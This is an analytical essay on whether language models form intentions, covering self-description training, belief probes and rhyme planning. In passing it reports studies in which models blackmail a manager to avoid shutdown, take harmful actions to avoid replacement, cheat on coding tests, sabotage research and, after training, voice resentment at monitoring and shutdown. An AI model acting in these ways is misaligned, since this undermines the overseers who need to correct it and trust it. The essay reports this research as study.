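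It is hard to say what the model learned from the aligned documents. They depict AIs behaving well and give the AIs' reasons, so they are not purely declarative. The model may have learned what AIs do, what AIs care about, or only which answer an AI gives to this sort of question. Two other results suggest that it learned something fairly narrow. The documents made little difference to the model's scores for the five traits that personality tests usually measure. And Tice and colleagues found that training on fiction about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than training on documents about the kinds of situation in the test.

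### How far the effect reaches

A follow-up in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, trained a more capable model, similar to o4-mini, on the same documents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. During this stage, one copy of the model got 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another got the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third got neither. All three then went through post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

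The three models came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps between them were smaller. On most of the seven tests of chat behaviour, the two kinds of document had about the same effect, and the models given either kind did at least as well as the model given neither. The models did not differ significantly on average when they worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

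If models simply act out what they have learned about AIs, the misaligned documents should have made this model behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got their largest effects from about 500 million tokens, on a much weaker model, so the amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the result.

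Later training can also remove the effect of a description. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents. According to the documents, empathy for animals and other non-human beings comes naturally to an AI system once its developers have taught it to be honest, useful and safe. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on compassionate conversations scored 40%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples.

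People forget their intentions too, but if training on unrelated conversations is enough to remove a tendency, the model doesn't seem to have been settled on anything.

### Descriptions as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues explain why descriptions would affect behaviour with what they call the persona selection model. They hold that post-training selects and refines the Assistant from the many characters the network learned to imitate in pretraining, so anything in the training text can be evidence about what the Assistant is like. A German reply from the Assistant and an article describing it as a German speaker are both evidence that it speaks German. In either case, the network then produces what such a character would say.

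In symbols, let *D* be the training text and let each *h* be a hypothesis about the character. The probability of a reply *x* to a prompt *c* is then

P(*x* | *c*, *D*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *D*) × P(*x* | *c*, *h*)

A description changes the first factor, the network's credence in each hypothesis. Suppose the network starts with a credence of 0.02 that Pangolin answers in German, and an article saying so is 50 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One article raises the credence to about 0.5, and a second, independent article to about 0.98. If the prompt then calls for a reply from Pangolin, the reply will almost certainly be in German, although nothing in the calculation represents a wish to speak German.

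Real networks fall well short of this ideal, but they do seem to treat text as evidence to some extent. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The training text also described some of the chatbots without naming a source, and these descriptions agreed with one source more often than the other. When they agreed with the more reliable source 75% of the time, the model gave that source's description of the remaining chatbots in 92% of cases. This tested only what the model reported about the chatbots, not whether it could act as they would.

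The persona selection model doesn't obviously explain why 300 paraphrases worked when 300 copies failed. Perhaps the copies counted as one report and the paraphrases as many. A simpler explanation is that the network learned the repeated sentence as a string of words. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "Smith was the mayor of Icardsville" could not supply the name when a sentence began with the town. What a network learns can therefore depend heavily on word order.

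The idea that training attaches to a particular character has better support. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude, although it often behaved badly as Claude too.

If training does attach to characters, putting a good character into the pretraining text will help only to the extent that post-training turns the Assistant into that character. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person comments, in which a well-meaning persona reflected on the text, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the persona.

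Minder and colleagues also found that comments spread throughout pretraining changed which values the model prioritized, but the same comments added at the end did not. Tice and colleagues, however, got large effects from late documents. The results may be compatible, because Minder and colleagues' comments show the character speaking, while Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe AIs from the outside.

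According to the persona selection model, a description changes the network's estimate of a character. The estimate affects the output only because the network already tends to produce whatever the character would say. An accurate estimate doesn't require the character to have an intention. A novelist can write a man who answers questions in German because he has decided to, or one who mutters German in his sleep without intending to.

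### Descriptions combined with other training

Descriptions seem to have the most effect when examples of behaviour follow them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about what the model values. One set attributed its taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American opinions.

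The conversations were identical, so the documents must have determined what the models learned from the conversations. Copies that had the documents without the cheese conversations showed the new preferences less strongly. But the documents describe what the model values, so a Humean can easily accommodate this result.

Li and colleagues used the same method to stop models from taking harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on both documents and examples reduced the rate of such actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples with written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, although with many more examples the second model did about as well as it had with both. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also combined the two stages, to instil good traits in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the chat training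 was effective at making the traits robust.

Training a model on documents can also fail to change what it learns from its conduct, even when it endorses them. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often start to behave badly in unrelated ways. A prompt stating that cheating is acceptable during training can prevent this. On the persona selection model, the prompt works because cheating with permission is not evidence of a bad character. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) put the same message into 56,000 documents and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when the researchers argued with it, and approved of its own cheating.

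But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not given the documents. The documents seem to have made the misalignment worse. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. They conclude that documents can add a new association much more reliably than override an old one.

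If they are right, it should help to start with a word that has no associations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents stating that AIs may behave unsafely where the token appears and behave normally elsewhere. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in the presence of the token. Without the token, it behaved badly in other ways 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But the method didn't work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought the bad behaviour back. Most of the documents also included sample transcripts, so the model had seen examples of the unsafe behaviour as well as a description of it.

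### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses a description of intended character to train the models it releases. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and conduct the company intends for Claude, and write that the content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Most of the detailed public evidence for this effect comes from experiments by Kutasov and colleagues.

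In one of their tests, the model acts as an email agent and discovers that it is about to be shut down and that the manager responsible is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Training the model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't mention such situations and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so the model had to extend what it had learned to a new case. The descriptions in the documents account for only part of the drop, since adding the stories reduced the rate of bad behaviour in this and similar tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

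Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is some evidence that they had done more than memorise it, but the models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, so better recall may not be why they blackmailed less.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning designed to make a model less harmful. This safety training may be why Kutasov and colleagues had more success than OpenAI, whose reinforcement learning included none. They also described Claude in particular, whereas OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general.

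Anthropic has used these methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But the company also improved its example conversations and made its reinforcement learning more varied, so these models' results don't show how much the constitution contributed. It would be useful to know whether documents of the form "Claude tends to do this" change behaviour as much as those of the form "Claude prefers to do this". If they do, describing a preference may add little to describing the behaviour.

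Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained when they added conversations in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take the difference as a sign that the model doesn't yet fully identify with the character in the documents.

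## Whether a trained self-description is the model's own belief about what it will do

For a cognitivist, an intention must involve the agent's own belief about what it will do. A description that a model learns in training might not be a belief, or the thing that believes it might not be the thing that acts. The description might also cover what the model is like but not what it will do now, or it might be accurate without causing the behavior it describes. Models that answer differently about Claude and about "you" may have learned a description of Claude without believing that it applies to them.

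### Whether it is a belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model could store information without believing it. They compare this to tracks in snow, which carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about animals. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. Pretraining shapes a network's internal states only to predict text, so a false state that improves the predictions is not a mistake. They conclude that a base model may have no beliefs, while a model also trained for truthfulness can have some. If they are right, the GPT-3 models that learned about Pangolin may have had no beliefs about it.

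This argument depends heavily on how a state came about. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer the related claim that a system which only predicts text can't know anything. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and this produced brains that keep track of what is true. A network could likewise keep track of the truth as a means to predicting text. The comparison also raises a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If the process that shaped a state always set its standard of correctness, a false belief that helped people to reproduce wouldn't be a mistake.

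Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to ask whether some internal state does the work of a belief. They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is usually right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true doesn't also mark "Paris is not in France" as true, and rewording the sentence makes no difference.
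- Uniformity: the model marks claims as true in the same way whether they are about cities or plants.
- Use: the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough by itself. A probe is a small program that reads a network's internal states. One built by other researchers could tell true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". To test whether a model uses an internal state, an experimenter has to interfere with that state. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the experimenter alters the state that encodes "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

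The Pangolin models do rather badly by these standards. They could state a chatbot's task far more reliably than they could carry it out, which suggests that they weren't using the description to guide their behavior. Accuracy is hard to apply here, because a self-fulfilling belief may be true only because the model has it. An experimenter could test whether an internal state tracks the truth about ordinary facts, then look for the same state when the model is asked about its own conduct, but this works only if the model represents both kinds of belief in the same way.

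Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs help predict what it does, without looking inside the model. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which way the results of a social science experiment had gone. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three for a probability and 13 for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

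Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single credence, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes is then given by

logit P(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z* / (1 − *z*). The numbers *α* and *β* belong to the decision, and *β* is positive, so a model that is more confident of illness is more likely to order the test. Suppose *β* is 2 and *α* is such that the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. Then it would order the test about 94% of the time at a credence of 0.5, and about 16% of the time at 0.1.

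Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, or the other way round. For the most capable models, these predictions usually ranked the cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. For example, they often needed more confidence to say yes when the prompt presented the choice as a bet.

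None of the three areas concerned a model's own behavior, but the same method would apply to it. An experimenter could ask a model trained on the Pangolin sentences how likely its next reply is to be in German, whether to warn a user who reads only English, and whether to accept a bet on the reply's language. If a single credence explained all the answers, the model would have more than a learned association between a name and a language.

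Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for beliefs inside two models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. They asked the models factual questions, often adding a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied its internal states into a second run of the same model, which described their content in words. They took the belief in Paris to be more dominant the more often these descriptions contained "Paris" rather than "New York".

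Their scale runs from −1, where the false answer dominates completely, to 1, where the true one does. Gemma's median score was 0.45 without a false claim and −0.35 with one. It was still 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer only in a harmless sentence like "New York is a city", so mentioning the wrong answer doesn't by itself explain the drop.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took a state that encoded the answer the model was not going to give and added it to the model's reasoning. This shifted the odds between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted even if the final answer stayed the same. The result is good evidence that the model uses such states in choosing its answer, but the study requires little for a state to count as a belief. A state decoded as "New York"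 might be part of the thought that the user is wrong about New York. They reduce this problem by averaging over all of the reasoning, but they don't remove it.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Most of a person's beliefs stay the same when she walks into another room. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model's beliefs can change from one prompt to the next, so an experimenter who establishes that a model holds a belief in one context can't assume it holds that belief in another.

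In one experiment, researchers told Google's Gemini in the instructions at the start of a conversation that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini stopped calling itself Qwen only after long questioning with strong contrary evidence, or after prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the instructions were "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was enough. That also nearly always worked after prompts from a published test of honesty, one of which cast Gemini as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. Gemini had answered that prompt as if writing a short story, describing the agent snapping to attention.

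Smith and colleagues suggest that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed, whereas the other prompts led it to play a role. This resembles Clark's distinction between believing something and assuming it for the sake of argument. If they are right, the same model can either believe a description of itself or only assume it, depending partly on how plausible the description is.

Internal states can be just as changeable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in Gemma 3's internal states that separated true answers from false ones, even when the prompt told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. By the end, the pattern had reversed for questions such as whether the model has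 subjective experiences. Gemma's accuracy on these questions, by the researchers' key, fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the pattern flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues think this is role-play and not a change of belief. Either way, what a model represents about itself seems much easier to shift than what it represents about science. This counts against finding intentions in those self-representations, since an intention has to be reasonably settled.

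Some kinds of training have a deeper effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the characters of historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and tested them on false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that an aether transmits light waves. They used a probe to measure how far training had moved these claims from the model's average for false statements (0) towards its average for true ones (1). They also challenged the model on each claim and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3.

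| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because its claims included denials of historical atrocities and other harmful falsehoods. Character training starts from a short constitution. The model learns to prefer replies that fit the constitution, then trains on the character's descriptions of itself. Character training therefore combines self-descriptions with examples of conduct, much as developers do, and it produced firm behaviour with only a modest internal change. Simply answering in character changed very little except what the model said.

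### Whose belief it is

Cognitivism requires the believer and the agent to be the same. If someone else believes that Hannah will paint the kitchen, that belief isn't her intention, however much it influences her. With a language model, it is unclear who or what would be both believer and agent. Wilder asks in a blog post whether the believer is the base model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation.

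The most obvious candidate for the holder of the belief is the network, since its weights store the description and it produces every reply. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report David Chalmers's objections to this view. He argues that the network is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The seven chatbots illustrate the second objection, because the same network learned that Pangolin answers in German and that Albatross answers incorrectly, which are compatible as beliefs about two characters but would be a strange description of one agent.

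A single conversation is a better candidate in some ways, because it has states of its own. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So what a model believes about a case depends partly on the conversation, although predictions from one piece of reasoning to another still worked to some extent.

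The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a conversation holds together well enough to have a mind, because little except the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on internal results from earlier tokens. In a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the computation at the 101st token has 64,000 such connections to the first 100 tokens.

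They tested this on a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 to call itself a "ghost in the machine". They edited the stored results of the model's own turns but left the transcript unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the edited model called itself a language model every time, and the unedited one called itself a ghost every time. The model's answer therefore depended on more than the words in the transcript.

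A conversation is hard to treat as the holder of the belief because it starts after training and may be over in a minute. It can inherit a description from the weights, much as Hannah wakes up on Thursday with the intention she formed on Wednesday. But it can't intend to do anything after it ends, and thousands of other conversations inherit the same description.

The remaining candidate is the Assistant, the character that the description is about and that gives the replies. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a mind might be the set of mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever a certain character is active. Such a mind would last from one conversation to the next, so it could keep a trained description of itself and act on it when it applied. This view fits cognitivism best, if such mechanisms exist. The evidence for them is preliminary and comes mostly from a few prominent characters,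 such as the helpful assistant. A character as minimal as Pangolin probably has no such set of mechanisms.

The self-fulfilling belief may still belong to the network and be about the Assistant. Suppose Ruth is writing a novel, and by chapter eight she expects her character Martin to leave his wife. She writes it because she expects it, so her expectation settles what Martin does. She knows this, but she doesn't intend to leave anyone. She intends to finish the chapter. Martin may not intend to leave either, since Ruth's expectation would also be fulfilled if he wandered out of the house in a daze.

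A belief can determine what someone does without being anyone's intention to do it. Ruth's belief brings about Martin's departure, but she isn't the one who leaves. If Martin believes that he is leaving, his belief causes him to leave only within the story. If the network is related to the Assistant as Ruth is to Martin, then a trained belief that the Assistant answers in German could produce German answers without the network or the Assistant intending to give them.

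The comparison is weaker when the character's action is writing. Suppose Martin sends his wife a letter in German and Ruth includes the text. Ruth then intends to write German herself, although she doesn't intend to write to Martin's wife. Nearly everything a chatbot does is like this letter. And when the Assistant sends an email on a user's behalf, a real email goes out, whereas no real marriage ends when Martin leaves. Something real produces the German, and if it expects to do so, that expectation is about its own conduct. But it would then have to represent something like "I am going to write German", and a belief about Pangolin isn't enough for that.

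A novelist also keeps her own view of the world while she writes, and there is some evidence that models do the same when they play a part. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemma's internal states changed much less after it had supposedly written a story about a conscious language model than after it had played one in conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models that talk like Darwin mostly still represent his mistakes as false. Character training slightly narrows this gap between what a model says and what it represents as true. The novelist therefore seems a better comparison for a model playing Darwin than for a model whose developers have spent months training it to be one character.

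Whatever holds the belief must take the description to be about itself. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini whether it was likely to receive a certain prompt, Gemini tended to read "you" as any AI assistant. A model could likewise take "you answer in German" to be about assistants in general. That would be like Hannah believing that somebody in her house will paint the kitchen, rather than that she will.

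### Being cautious and declining a request

Descriptions of models are often about traits, whereas an intention is about doing something. "I am cautious" can be true of a model for years, even during tasks that require no caution, and it leaves open what the model will do next. Similarly, Hannah may believe that she is generous and still walk past a charity collector without intending to give anything. "Pangolin answers in German" falls between the two, since it describes a habit but also names the act.

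Suppose a model has learned that it is cautious, and a user who seems upset asks how much of a certain drug would be dangerous. For the belief about the trait to give rise to an intention, something like this would have to happen:

1. The model believes that it is cautious.
2. It recognises that caution matters for this request.
3. It works out that declining is the cautious thing to do.
4. It comes to believe, for these reasons, that it will decline.
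5. That belief guides the reply, for example by leading the model to look for a kind way of declining and to suggest where the user can get help.

A trained self-description could easily shape what a model does without the model forming a belief about what it will do. If training has linked cautious assistants with refusals, a question about drugs may trigger a refusal directly. The model would then have no belief about declining that could count as an intention.

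How the model reaches the fourth step also matters. If it reasons that cautious assistants decline such requests, so it will probably decline this one, it is only making a prediction, like the employee who foresees that he will tell off his boss. Marušić and Schwenkler would want the model to see some point in declining, such as keeping the user safe. On Velleman's theory, the trait itself gives the model a reason to decline, because declining makes sense to an agent who thinks of itself as cautious. Setiya would care mainly about the fifth step.

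An experimenter could test for these steps by changing what caution requires. For example, the prompt could make clear that the user is a nurse treating a patient who has taken the drug and that any delay is dangerous, so that answering is the cautious option. A model that acts on its belief about the trait should answer, but one with a learned link between drugs and refusals will probably still refuse.

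The models Berglund and colleagues tested were poor at combining even two facts about a chatbot, but the models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons at length before it replies has a much better chance of inferring "I will decline" from "I am cautious".

### Making it true or reporting it

A model's belief about its own conduct can be accurate without helping to produce that conduct. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jan Betley was training a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask it about its alignment, and it claimed to be misaligned. The training had consisted of code examples, so the model had learned the conduct directly, and its self-description was a by-product. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and others, 2025) examines models' awareness of behaviour they have learned.

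In the insecure-code example, the training on code explains why the model writes insecure code, so the self-description can't be the explanation. The self-description most likely arose because the training changed something that affects both the model's code and what it says about itself. Later studies found an internal pattern of roughly this kind. Strengthening it made models behave badly in many different ways, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour.

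In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already trained earlier models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

The predictions here follow the behaviour, much as the belief follows the will on Grice's theory, though they look like a modest version of Anscombe's knowledge without observation. Like Hannah's credence about rain, they can be perfectly accurate without affecting what they are about.

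There is also some evidence of influence the other way. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Chua and others (2025), who trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. Afterwards it said it disliked being monitored or shut down and wanted more autonomy, although the exchanges only covered consciousness. Perhaps the new belief about itself led to these attitudes. But training may instead have moved the model towards a familiar science fiction character who claims to be conscious and resents being switched off, in which case neither the belief nor the attitudes produced the other.

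Declarative training has the same ambiguity. The Pangolin sentences might strengthen a link between the name and German, while separately giving the model a true belief about Pangolin that has no effect. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the belief by itself. Starting with a model that has already learned to answer in German from descriptions alone, the experiment could go like this:

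1. Find the internal state that encodes "I answer in German", and check that it survives rewording and responds correctly to "not".
2. Weaken that state just before the model replies, without changing the prompt or the weights.
3. Record how often the model answers in German, and separately how often it predicts that it will.
4. Do the same with a state that encodes this claim about some other chatbot, in case the intervention just makes German words less likely.

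If the belief makes itself true, the model should answer in German less often. If the belief only reports a tendency, the model should stop predicting German answers but keep giving them. Binder and colleagues did roughly the reverse experiment, changing the behaviour by some other route and checking whether the belief changed too. A belief could pass both tests, as Hannah's confidence about swimming would, because it depends on her record and also affects whether she packs her bag.

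Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' method of adding a state to the model's reasoning could be adapted for the second step, although they used it on factual questions and ambiguous pronouns. They also had the models rate how strongly they held each of two competing beliefs, without telling the models what the ratings meant. After they added a state encoding the false answer to a factual question, Gemma gave its belief in that answer the highest rating 47% of the time, up from 17%. Changing an internal state can therefore also change a model's report of that state.

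Isolating a belief about the model itself would be harder. When Beckmann and Butlin edited Qwen's conversation, its answers about experience, morality and safety all moved towards those of an ordinary assistant, which suggests the edit changed the whole character rather than one belief. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Even if weakening the belief reduced the German answers, the belief might work as the insomniac's does, by triggering German without guiding the reply. To count as an intention, it would also have to influence how the model gets to a German answer, including which words it chooses on the way.

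## Plans a model forms while writing a response

The statement "Pangolin answers in German" covers every reply Pangolin will ever give, but most intentions are about one particular act. If models have anything like these intentions, they may be states that arise while a model responds to a prompt, such as a state that determines how the next line of a poem will end. These states are also easier to test than a belief stored in the weights, because an experimenter can change one and see the result a few words later.

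### Williams's five marks

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for such states in his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*. He collects five marks that philosophers have associated with intentions. As he explained in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he doesn't expect a clean yes or no, because a state can have some of the marks without the others:

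1. Directive function: this is direction of fit under another name. An intention to put beer in the fridge has to get someone to do it.
2. Range of time horizons: people intend to click their fingers now and to retire in thirty years.
3. Range of abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact movement of the arm, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves almost everything open.
4. Commitment: an intention selects one of several things a person might want, and it lasts unless she has a reason to reconsider.
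5. Planning: an intention leads to further intentions about means and rules out others that conflict with it.

Williams takes much of the last two marks from Bratman.

### Function vectors and output features

Williams applies these marks to two kinds of internal state that other researchers had already found. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by the word "up", a language model will usually continue with "down". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. Eric Todd and colleagues found an internal state that carries the task from the examples to the answer, and they called it a function vector. It consists of the outputs of certain attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. There are separate function vectors for giving opposites,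 translating English into Spanish and naming a country's capital. When the researchers added the vector for opposites while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare".

The other candidate comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model picked its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, the researchers used a second network that breaks Haiku's internal activity into about 30 million "features", each of which ideally stands for one thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Williams calls these output features because they promote something the model will write, rather than register something it has read.

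Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, producing lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers also injected a feature for a new word into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

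Williams finds some evidence of directive function in both candidates. "Give the opposite" is more abstract than "rabbit", since it applies to thousands of words rather than one, but it may be less abstract than it looks. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common, when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give opposites can keep the same intention for both kinds of question.

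The couplet is Williams's best example of planning. The feature for "rabbit" influences the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A feature for rhyming with "it" also seems to activate the features for both "rabbit" and "habit", much as a person with a goal thinks of possible ways to reach it.

### Weak commitment

Both candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the carrot line, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both affect what Haiku writes. Because a program samples each word, ten runs might give seven lines ending in "rabbit" and three ending in something else. Intentions shouldn't compete in this way, though desires can. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental, since these networks always have many features active at once and can do their job well enough by merely favoring one option over others.

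The variation between runs seems weak evidence against an intention. If we could replay Hannah's week ten times, she might choose the lake in three of them, and she would still be committed to painting in the other seven. It is stronger evidence that both words are active at once. A poet with two rhymes in mind hasn't decided yet either, so the state at the line break may be closer to deliberation than to intention. The important question is whether anything settles the choice before the last word.

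Williams allows that someone may yet find a state that does this. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a group of attention heads whose combined output encodes a model's immediate future actions, so they are a reasonable place to look. The paper also cites a finding by Goschke and Kuhl that people recognise an intention more readily while it is pending than after they have carried it out. A similar test for models would check whether the state fades once the model has done what the state represents.

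### Rhymes that a model represents but doesn't use

Anthropic's evidence came from one model that outsiders can't inspect. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To redirect a couplet from one rhyme to another, they ran the model on 85 first lines with each rhyme and averaged its internal activity at the end of the line. For rhymes with "sick" and "pain", the difference between the averages gave them a steering vector:

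*v* = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

The researchers added the vector *v* at a single token and let the model write the second line. Without the vector, one model had followed a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the vector added, it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

Steering changed the rhyme in all 23 models. To check whether it also changed the words before the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the final word. The model supplied the new rhyme about as often as it supplied the original one for lines written without steering, so the earlier words were leading up to the new rhyme.

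In most of the models, however, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. It had a pronounced effect at the line break in just two, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This makes the general result weaker evidence of planning. A vector added to the word "brick" may simply get the model to continue as if the line had ended in "pain", and changing the word the model has to rhyme with is not the same as changing a plan.

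*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested separately whether a model has a plan and whether it uses that plan. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. In all three model families they tested, the signal got stronger as the models got larger. They then copied the internal states at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, to see whether the model would switch rhymes.

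Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time, while no other model did so more than 7% of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, copying the states at the last word of the first line worked about three-quarters of the time, but copying them at the line break had almost no effect. So these models had information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently didn't use it. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up this information just by attending to the word before it. They used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is large.

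On any version of cognitivism, a state that encodes the coming rhyme without affecting it is at best an accurate prediction. The result also weakens some evidence for longer-range plans. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that probes applied to a model's state after the prompt can predict the length of the coming response, or the answer it will give at the end. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

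Under a stricter standard, a state counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write both a particular word and earlier words that suit it. One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before it reaches "accountant". The version of Qwen 3 with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often led models that would have chosen the wrong article to choose the right one.

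This is good evidence that a word the model hasn't written yet can determine what it writes before that word, though here the planned word is only one word ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models couplets to complete, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

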